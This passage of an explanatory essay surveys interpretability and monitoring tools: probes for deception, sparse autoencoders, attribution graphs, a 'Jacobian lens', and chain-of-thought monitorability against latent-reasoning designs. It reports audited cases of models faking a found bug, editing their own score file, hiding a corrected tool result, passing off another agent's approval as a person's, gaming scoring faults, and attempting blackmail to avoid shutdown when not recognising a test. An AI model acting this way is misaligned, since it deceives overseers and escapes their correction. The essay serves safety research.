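No such incentive could make the sparse design practical at its present cost. If a company spends $100 million training a model, a sparse model of equal ability would cost at least $10 billion to train, and each answer would cost 100 times as much to produce.

The designs also differ greatly in how much understanding they give people for the money. A concept layer is cheap partly because it comes after the rest of the network. In Steerling-8B, about 96% of the adjustable numbers are outside it. The layer can show that the concepts "contract law" and "agreement" made the model likely to answer "yes" when someone asked whether a contract was safe to sign. It cannot show how the model arrived at that answer, or whether the model detected a dangerous clause that did not affect it. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim to make the whole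 model understandable. The sparse circuits show the steps between input and output, but only for tasks as simple as closing a quotation.

Nobody has shown that this trade-off is unavoidable, and someone may find a way to make intermediate steps readable with only modest drawbacks. Larger sparse networks became both more capable and more readable, which is a reason to keep trying. But no design tested so far lets people follow the reasoning of a frontier model without drawbacks that its developer would probably reject.

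The two cheaper designs are worth testing further because companies could plausibly adopt them, and a concept layer that reliably flagged even a few dangerous behaviours would be useful. The tests should measure whether people find more of the flaws in a readable model than in an ordinary one, since that is what matters for safety and neither low loss nor good labels can establish it. Sparse models are a better investment as scientific instruments, because they can suggest how dense networks do simple things and provide cases with known answers for checking the tools researchers use on opaque models already in service.

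## Tools for understanding networks after training

In 2013 Muehlhauser's example of a tool for opaque networks was rule extraction, in which a program turns a trained network into a list of if–then rules. The rules usually imitate the network, so they can be easy to read but wrong about how it works, like the explanations Rudin criticised.

Researchers use newer tools to try to work out what a network's internal numbers mean. An activation is the list of numbers that a language model computes for a token at a particular layer.

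### Probes

A probe is a small formula that looks for one concept in an activation. To build one, researchers collect texts of two kinds, such as honest and deceptive answers, record the model's activation h for each, and train the formula to tell them apart:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ turns the total in brackets into a probability. If h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (1, 0.5, 2) and b is −1, the total is 2 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe's estimate of the chance of deception is σ(1.5), or about 82%. A real activation has thousands of numbers, but the calculation still takes little enough compute to run on every answer a model gives.

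In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, built probes like this for the model Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in the tests. The researchers still considered this performance insufficient as a robust defence.

False alarms alone would make such a probe hard to use. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of those but would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

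Researchers check a probe by testing it on new texts, preferably ones unlike those it learned from. If it does well, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not be using it. The probe may also have learned something that accompanies deception, such as a nervous tone. A stronger check is to shift the activation along the direction w and see whether the model becomes more or less deceptive.

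Probes also need labelled examples, and nobody has a collection of real schemes by advanced models. Researchers have to train probes on role-play or on models they have told to lie, and hope that the probes will also recognise real scheming.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to produce the list of concepts itself, without labels. It takes in activations from one place in the network and describes each as a sum of a few features from a very long list:

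f = max(0, W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d·f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which computes how active each feature is and sets negative values to zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the features. In the original version, training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part of the loss is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with feature activity and so encourages the autoencoder to use few features.

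Suppose h is (3, 4), both b's are zero, and the decoder has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could rebuild h exactly from the first two features, with activities of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activity of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the pair and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. An encoder with rows (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) would compute −1, −2 and 5, and setting the negative values to zero would leave only the third feature active.

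The sum of the error and the penalty is lowest when the activity is 4.95, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error. The penalty therefore makes the description slightly wrong even in this tiny example. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the most active features.

Researchers measure how much an autoencoder misses by putting the rebuilt activations back into the running model and checking how much worse it predicts text. In 2024, Leo Gao and his colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. With the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation used for GPT-4.

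Researchers test what individual features do by altering them. In 2024 Anthropic increased the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began mentioning the bridge in answers about unrelated subjects. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about, but it does not rule out other roles that the feature's label omits.

#### A practical comparison with probes

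In work published in March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders helped with a task developers need to do, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They trained detectors on one collection of prompts and tested them on unfamiliar kinds, including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards.

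An ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that could use only one autoencoder feature did not fit its training prompts well. With about 20 features, a detector did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half the gap. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

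The ordinary probe had the advantage of using the whole activation, including whatever the autoencoder lost. The researchers also knew which concept they wanted and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder should help most when nobody knows what to look for. One did help with the planted hostility to AI regulation in AuditBench, but even there, tools that worked from outside the model did better.

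### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder can show that a model represents both Dallas and Texas, but not whether one led to the other. An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that contributed to a particular answer and how they influenced each other. The method comes from *Circuit Tracing*, an Anthropic paper of March 2025. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling.

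The input is one prompt and the answer the model gave. The researchers then produce the graph in four steps:

1. They train a replacement for the network's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features that are each active only occasionally. They do this once for each model.
2. They run the prompt and copy the original model's attention patterns. Wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's, they add the difference as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
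3. They work backwards from the answer and calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.
4. They remove the weak contributions and group features with similar meanings.

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour Austin. The Dallas features also connected directly to Austin. The model therefore seemed to reason in two steps and use a memorised shortcut at the same time.

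The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name the capitals of other states, and replacing the Texas features with California features made it answer "Sacramento". They had grouped and labelled the features before running these tests, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

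Some of their other checks are weaker than they look. When the researchers alter a feature, they hold its value fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects within those layers will match the graph automatically. They consider changes in the model's final answer the most important evidence.

#### What the graphs revealed

The method can find things people were not looking for. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model sometimes planned rhymes before writing a line, though they had expected it to write one word at a time and find a rhyme only at the end. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the next line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

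They also traced the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit faults in how its answers were scored. Features for those faults were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the subject was unrelated. When someone asked for the best ingredient for soup, the model answered "Chocolate", because it had learned in training that the scoring favoured chocolate in recipes. Suppressing the features for scoring faults changed the answer to "vegetables". However, most of the influence towards chocolate came from ordinary cooking features with no visible connection to scoring, so an investigator who followed only the strongest connections might have missed the role of the scoring faults.

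#### How often they help

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from these successes, and even in those cases their graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic adds that some of the mechanisms the tools appear to reveal may be artefacts of the tools themselves.

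The method is also slow. An experienced person can usually understand a successful graph within one or two hours, and testing it takes longer. At an hour and a half each, understanding 1,000 graphs would take one person most of a working year. Anthropic (2025) released software that lets outsiders make graphs for popular open models, so other researchers can share the work.

For safety, the greatest difficulty is interpreting a graph that shows nothing wrong. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important problems, so a clean result should reassure people only slightly. Suppose a graph would reveal a certain flaw in a quarter of the cases where it exists and never raise a false alarm. If an auditor thought there was a 10% chance of the flaw, a clean graph would lower that only to 7.7%.

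Some errors arise because researchers study a replacement for the model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce these errors by taking their units from the model's own weights. They approximate a table of weights as the product of two tables, A and B, that are mostly zeros. Each unit between A and B then has only a few connections, which makes circuits easier to draw. They test whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary much as OpenAI's team did with its sparse models.

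Yan and colleagues' method needed less than 1% as much data as methods that were equally close to the original model, and it usually found circuits with fewer connections. But A times B only approximates W. The researchers replaced one table at a time in models of up to 27 billion adjustable numbers. They replaced all the main tables at once only in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and had to train the result further. Even a circuit with fewer connections may consist of units that nobody can name.

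### Reading the words a model could say

Features and units need labels because they are only numbered entries in a list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) avoids this problem by describing each activation with words from the model's own vocabulary. These are the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

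To find out, they calculate how a tiny change in a layer's activation would change the numbers in the network's last layer, and average the answer over 1,000 texts. This gives a table J for each layer, which they need to compute only once per model. For a new activation h, the score of every word is then

scores = W_U · norm(J·h)

W_U is the model's own table for turning its final numbers into scores for words, and "norm" adjusts their scale. In a simplified case with two internal numbers and no rescaling, each unit of the first might raise the score of "spider" by 3 on average, and each unit of the second might lower it by 1. An activation of (2, 1) would then give "spider" a score of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the tool the Jacobian lens because a table of such effects is called a Jacobian.

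The researchers tried the lens on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the part of the activation that stood for "spider" with the part for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new intermediate step in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

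The readable words make up a small part of an activation but have a large effect. In a related test with 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues worked out the model's representation of each intermediate step without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens can read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of cases, and this fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the readable words further on.

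But the model does not use the readable words for everything. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model processed a question about a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. It still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens might similarly miss a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic.

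#### What auditors found with it

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's tests and audits, includes a case in which the model received false search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and instead reported made-up progress in interpretability. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results. The model had apparently classed them as an attempt to manipulate it, which helps to explain its strange answer.

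Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to four cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic carried out before releasing the model in February 2026:

- The model failed to find a bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the moment the model changed course, and "fake" before any such word appeared in its text.
- Instead of improving a program's performance, the model edited the file that contained its score. The lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic".
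- A tool gave a wrong result, and the model substituted the right one without telling anyone. The lens showed "hiding" and "secret".
- The model had another AI agent approve an action, then treated the approval as if a person had given it. The lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "unsafe".

In each case, people could see the misconduct in the record of what the model wrote and did. The lens added evidence that the misconduct was deliberate, meaning that the model represented its action as deceptive while carrying it out. This could help a developer decide how to respond, since an honest mistake and a concealed one may need different fixes. But these cases are weaker evidence that the lens would find misconduct that auditors had missed.

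Two models with planted flaws test that better. In one, which exploited faults in its scoring, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated questions, such as what 17 times 23 is. They did not appear in a similar model without the flaw. In the other, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary coding requests but not on other subjects. The researchers already knew about both flaws when they chose which words to count. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice the important words in thousands of lists.

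#### Whether a model knows it is being tested

The lens may also help detect when a model recognises that it is being tested, which makes outside tests unreliable. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model's written reasoning described the scenario as a test in 71% of runs, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, the model described the scenario as a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

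On this evidence, the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies language models, offers another explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Removing these directions might just stop the model from writing words such as "test", and a model that has not written that it is being tested may then behave differently. He still expects some real effect, because the model did not attempt blackmail even in the original runs where it never mentioned a test.

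#### A repair based on the lens

If models reason with words they could say, training a model to answer questions differently might also change how it behaves when it isn't questioned. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by interrupting Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asking it to reflect, and training it to answer with ethical principles relevant to the task. When they then tested it without interruptions, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 in cases where an agent had invented a software bug. The score rose to 0.22 when they removed the words connected with ethics from the model's activations.

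This result is promising for the last step of Muehlhauser's argument, in which developers correct what they find. But the training also changes the words that auditors would read. If a model has learned to represent "honest" and "ethical" in every difficult situation, those words are less informative about whether it is behaving honestly, so auditors would need other tools to check the correction.

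### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

In May 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that trying to explain networks through their smallest parts had absorbed a great deal of talent and money for over a decade and produced little of practical use. Several methods had looked promising and then disappointed, with autoencoders a recent example. In another case, DeepMind researchers had spent months working out how a large model answered multiple-choice questions, but their explanation held up only partly when the questions changed.

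Hendrycks and Hiscott attribute this record to the fact that large models are complex systems, like the weather or a brain. They think an explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to omit most of what a model does. They would rather start with patterns across the whole network and examine smaller parts only when necessary, as meteorologists study storms rather than individual molecules. Hendrycks had helped develop one such approach, representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's activations for concepts such as honesty and uses them to monitor or steer the model.

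The argument from complexity is a convincing reason to doubt that people can understand everything a model does, but a less convincing reason to doubt tools that answer a single question. A short explanation of why a model said "chocolate" does not have to cover how it translates French. Probes and representation engineering also use internal numbers, so the disagreement is mostly about where to start and how to divide the money.

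Lindsey and colleagues had already given the main argument for starting with the parts. Researchers can often test a hypothesis with a method as simple as a probe, but finding the right hypothesis may be the hardest step. For example, the team would probably not have thought to look for "rabbit" at a line break. They expect guessing the right hypothesis to become harder as models grow more capable, although they also call simpler methods complementary to their own.

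Nanda took a position between these in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also from May 2025. He had spent years building the field but recommended its tools only as one safeguard among several, so that if a model got past one, another might catch it. The tools leave some of the network unexplained, and failing to find deception with them does not prove its absence. He thought testing a model from the outside also had serious weaknesses.

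#### Judging tools by their usefulness

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposed choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on concrete tasks, and trying the simplest method first. Partial understanding would be enough if it helped with the task. Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding was still worth pursuing, and cited the progress on circuits as a sign that it was possible.

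The pragmatic standard is easier for a funder to apply because it requires a new tool to beat the best simple alternative, such as a probe or a well-chosen set of prompts. DeepMind's autoencoders failed that test on harmful requests, and so did the internal tools that Karvonen and colleagues gave to an AI predictor. However, a funder who used only this standard might abandon slow work that would eventually make much better tools possible, and would not be able to see the mistake from the quick results.

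Nanda applied the standard to the Jacobian lens in his commentary. He reproduced its central results on another company's open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and thought the lens worth trying on Google's Gemini models. It also seemed to need little data, working with as few as ten short texts. He expects auditors to use it mainly at the start of an investigation, to suggest explanations they might not have considered. He expects too many false positives for it to be as useful in confirming those explanations. The lens is easier to build than an autoencoder but misses concepts that have no one-word name.

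### How close the tools are to finding most problems

Anthropic's goal is to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Nobody can directly measure how close the tools are to that goal, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in any large model.

When researchers plant flaws in a model, they know what a tool should find, and tools so far have fallen well short of finding it all. In AuditBench, tools that examine a model's internals helped the investigator only modestly with the easiest models and slightly hindered it with those trained harder not to confess. The newer lens might do better, but its published successes are mostly selected cases, and Nanda wants more data on its reliability. He writes that basically no existing interpretability technique reliably flags everything important.

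The tools are much better at explaining a problem someone has already noticed than at finding a new one. They can show that a model represented its own action as fake, or which features made it recommend chocolate. For Muehlhauser's purpose, they also have to find dangerous flaws that nobody has noticed, and few experiments have tested whether they can do this when investigators aren't told what to look for.

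Developers could start measuring now how well these tools reveal problems in a network. Before each release, a team that could see only evidence from inside the network would list every problem it expected and its confidence in each. The company would then compare this list with the problems that testers and users found over the following year. It would learn what share of those problems the tools had revealed and how many warnings were false, though it still would not know about flaws that everyone had missed.

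## Reasoning in plain language, and architectures that would hide it

Recent language models usually write out their working before they answer a hard question. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and anyone with access to it can read it without a probe or an autoencoder. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, thinks reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*).

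Companies trained models to write out their reasoning because this let the models solve harder problems, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the safety benefit as a coincidence. Unlike written reasoning, the other readable designs that researchers have tried on language models all made them somewhat less capable or more expensive.

That advantage may not last. Engineers have designed several kinds of network that could do a lot of latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning that happens in a model's internal numbers and never appears as text. Developers can therefore choose between a more transparent technology and a less transparent one, much as Muehlhauser's proposal imagines, though here the more transparent one is already in use.

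### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, probably around 100 in the largest models. To produce a token, it works through them from bottom to top. Each layer can use the results of lower layers, including their results for earlier tokens. Results from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the token the model has just written, which goes back in at the bottom.

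Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of reasoning, where each step depends on the one before, must pass through the chain of thought at some point. Suppose a puzzle takes 1,000 such steps and each layer can do one. A model with 100 layers must run through its layers ten times, so it has to write something down at least nine times before it finishes.

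This shows that the text carries information the model needs, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect people to understand it because models first learn to predict human writing, and so tend to use words roughly as people do. This kind of transparency could end if developers changed either the architecture, which forces the model to write, or the training, which makes the writing readable.

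Models also tend to write out reasoning they could do silently. Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency useful but less robust than a need to write reasoning out, because later training could remove the tendency. The need helps with safety only if the most dangerous actions take a lot of reasoning. They think this is likely for many of the worst actions, such as sabotage that requires planning ahead, but call it an open question.

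### Counting the steps between readable points

The argument depends on what counts as "sufficiently long". The number of layers is a poor measure, because one layer can contain much more computation than another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more exact one, opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation an architecture allows between two points that people can read.

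To calculate it, they break the network into very simple operations. Each one either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to a single number. Together these operations form a circuit. Operations that do not depend on each other can happen at the same time, so only the longest path through the circuit matters:

depth(f) = the smallest value, over all circuits C that compute f, of the longest path in C

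The definition allows only circuits of a reasonable size. Otherwise, a gigantic table listing the answer to every possible input would count as a shallow way to compute anything. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so researchers take a circuit they know about and report its depth as an upper limit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output:

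- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero. That takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds up the products (2 steps, because it can add two pairs at once and then add the results), and sets negative totals to zero (1 step). That takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds up the products, which takes 3 steps.

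The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Making both hidden layers twice as wide would raise it only to 11, because adding eight numbers takes one more step than adding four. Doubling the number of hidden layers would raise it to 17.

In an ordinary language model, people can read every token, so the longest opaque chain is the work that goes into producing one token. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 27 billion adjustable numbers, the upper limit is

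11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the logarithm is 17 and the depth is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text would add only 20 steps. The smallest model in the family, with 1 billion adjustable numbers, has a depth of 4,490, so a model 27 times as large is only 2.6 times as deep.

#### How depth grows in other architectures

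The next table compares four architectures. L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in an activation, and R is the number of latent reasoning steps. The last two columns apply the formulas to an invented model with 100 layers and 8,192 values per activation, processing a text of 131,072 tokens. The version with latent reasoning takes 10,000 reasoning steps, or 20,000 when the text is twice as long.

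| Architecture | Depth grows in proportion to | Invented model | Text twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | L × (log T + log D) | 3,000 | 3,100 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.7 million | 3.4 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning | L × R × (log T + log D) | 30 million | 62 million |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No limit | No limit | No limit |

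These figures leave out constant factors, so they are useful only for comparing the rows. A recurrent network carries a running summary from each token to the next in its internal numbers. With continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activation back into its first layer instead of writing a token. With a persistent memory, it stores activations and reads them again later, perhaps in another conversation. It can then process and store them again, so there is no limit to how much unseen work can go into one stored item.

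#### Whether mixtures of experts are deeper

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates depth from a model's code in a few seconds. For the Gemma 3 models, its figures are about 28% higher than their hand calculations. They tried it on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many feed-forward parts, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for this model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many adjustable numbers per token. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary models.

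The comparison exaggerates the difference. The test model had 28 layers and processed a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma 3 12B has 48 layers and the program assumed a text of Gemma's maximum length. Dividing each depth by the model's number of layers reduces the gap from a factor of 2.8 to 1.6.

The program's later figure of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, is too high, so it is not evidence against the earlier conclusion, even though the program gives only 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, which is larger and has no experts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. To save time, the software sorts the tokens so that each expert can process its share together, then restores their original order. The program counts the sorting as depth, although it contributes nothing to the model's reasoning. Because the figure for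 Gemma 4 31B also comes from the program, it should be compared with the program's 14,856 for Gemma 3 27B, not with the 11,662 calculated by hand.

### DiffusionGemma

Any figure for opaque serial depth depends on which points count as readable. This hardly matters for an ordinary chain of thought, but it makes an enormous difference for DiffusionGemma, a model that Google DeepMind released in June 2026. Like Steerling-8B, it is a diffusion model, and it writes a whole block of text at once:

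1. It starts with a block of random tokens.
2. It predicts every token in the block, keeps the predictions it is fairly sure of, and replaces the others with new random tokens.
3. It passes the block to the next round, together with a list of numbers for each position.
4. It repeats this up to 48 times, then starts the next block.

People can read the tokens, but the lists of numbers are harder to read. Each list is an average of the lists for the possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. If "cat" were (1, 0) and "dog" were (0, 1), a position that was 60% likely to be "cat" and 40% likely to be "dog" would get (0.6, 0.4). The model can therefore represent several possible tokens at once without showing them in the text.

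If the lists are unreadable, the longest opaque chain runs through all 48 rounds, and the program calculates a depth of 608,016. That is 28.6 times the depth of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model on which Google based DiffusionGemma. If the lists are readable, each chain ends with its round, and the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. Both ratios are rough because the program's mistake about sorting affects all three depths. The larger ratio is also a worst case, since DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds.

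#### Testing whether the lists are readable

Engels and colleagues tested whether they could replace each list with a few tokens that people can read. They kept the probability of each token that was at least 3% likely and spread the rest evenly over all other tokens. In the example, this would keep "cat" and "dog" but erase any pattern among hundreds of very unlikely words. The model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

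They then examined the surviving tokens in answers to 800 prompts from real users. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of these tokens matched the final token in the same position or a nearby one, or were close to it in meaning. The lists were therefore mostly guesses at the finished text.

This is good but not conclusive evidence for the lower figure. The first experiment shows that the model could do without the discarded information on average across those tests, but it might still use that information on particular problems. The tokens that fitted none of the categories could be noise or part of some reasoning. Engels and colleagues say that their argument is not airtight, and that the result may depend on how Google trained this model. Heavier training on getting the right answer could make the lists much harder to read.

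#### Readable snapshots and an understandable process

People may be able to read what a model has at the end of every round without understanding how it got from one round to the next. Engels and colleagues call being able to read each round's result variable transparency, and understanding the steps between rounds algorithmic transparency. (Lipton used the latter term for understanding how training produces a model.) An ordinary chain of thought often provides both, because the model writes it in order and each step tends to explain the next. DiffusionGemma can change any token in any round, so the order of the finished text may be quite different from the order in which the model worked it out.

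For example, they asked it how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. It first leaned towards a two-digit answer such as 12, then towards 9. While filling in the reasoning further down, it changed the answer to 8, which is correct. Someone who saw only the finished text would think the model had the answer from the start.

In another case, the model had to continue a series of numbers in which each term depended on earlier ones, writing "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 does not appear in the finished answer, but people can find it in the snapshots if somebody keeps them and knows where to look.

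The model also sometimes holds two versions of a passage at once. In the question about squares, it briefly gave similar weight to a sentence with a one-digit answer and to the same sentence shifted to make room for two digits. Engels and colleagues have so far seen this only with spacing. If a later model did it with two different plans, people might struggle to tell which words belonged to which plan.

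DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on tests of how much a model's text reveals about how it reached its answer. But most of its answers spanned several blocks, which it writes in order, as an ordinary model writes its tokens. So the result may not hold for a model that does all its reasoning within one very large block.

### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Engels and colleagues could argue that DiffusionGemma's lists were readable only after Google had trained the model and they had studied it. A developer who is choosing an architecture needs an answer earlier. In work that first appeared in September 2026, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a rule that people can apply before training begins. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

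- The model first learned to produce its output there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Nobody has added new kinds of output whose meaning does not come from that material.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats the output as a different type of data.

By this rule, DiffusionGemma is a deep model, because it passes lists of numbers from round to round alongside the text. A diffusion model that passed on only tokens would be shallow. Sheffield and colleagues consider the work on DiffusionGemma worthwhile, but they doubt that tools for reading internal numbers can fully replace a chain of thought, and they expect the tools to work less well on larger models.

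The rule is easier to apply than a test of the finished model, but it is less informative about what people can read. If further training turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the text would still count as readable because it began as an imitation of human writing. The depth also stays the same if a model learns to do several reasoning steps at once without writing them down. Sheffield and colleagues accept these limits and want developers to use depth alongside direct tests of how informative the text is.

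They give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

The invented model with 100 layers would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Their method of counting also lets a single operation do more than the earlier method did, so they get a depth of 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, compared with the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. A depth therefore means little without the method used to calculate it, and the best way to report one is as a multiple of the depth of a well-known model.

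#### How fast depth has been growing

Using this measure, Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of openly available models had grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token, so a model that uses 16 times as many parameters is about twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth should double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000.

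Latent reasoning would break this pattern. A model that fed its activations back in for 1,000 steps would be 1,000 times as deep as one that wrote a token at each step. Some recurrent networks, such as Mamba, are only moderately deeper than transformers, because their calculations can be rearranged to run mostly in parallel.

The measure is less reliable for two recent Chinese models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescales groups of 16 numbers through a long series of repeated steps, which adds 12,200 to its depth. These steps use nothing the model has learned, so they could not contain dangerous reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, which is deeper because it carries information from token to token in its internal numbers, although they think that adding layers to reach the same depth would be worse.

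### The choice over Astra

In September 2026, the news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of GPT-6 Astra. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Kahn explains that this can make a model much cheaper to run.

Running 60 layers twice gives a model about the same depth as 120 ordinary layers, so a looped model need not be deeper than an ordinary one. But a developer can easily increase the number of repetitions, and running the same 60 layers 20 times would be like having 1,200. Buck Shlegeris, the head of the research organisation Redwood Research, did not know whether Astra's reasoning was much harder to follow than that of earlier models. According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos en seguridad* (2026), he was concerned that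 OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Several of the experts in Kahn's article were also less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reportedly discussed it too, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report based on American ones.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that the company cared deeply about being able to follow its models' reasoning. He and his colleagues said they had limited their use of loops to keep that reasoning legible. He expected the reasoning to become harder to monitor, but for reasons that did not depend on such changes in architecture. He also said the depth of OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

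That is a tiny change compared with what continuous latent reasoning would bring, but at the rate ordinary transformers have been deepening, doubling their depth would take several years. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been slightly shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Written reasoning was never complete evidence of how a model reaches its answers. According to Mint's *Caution*, OpenAI said its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model, although Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear.

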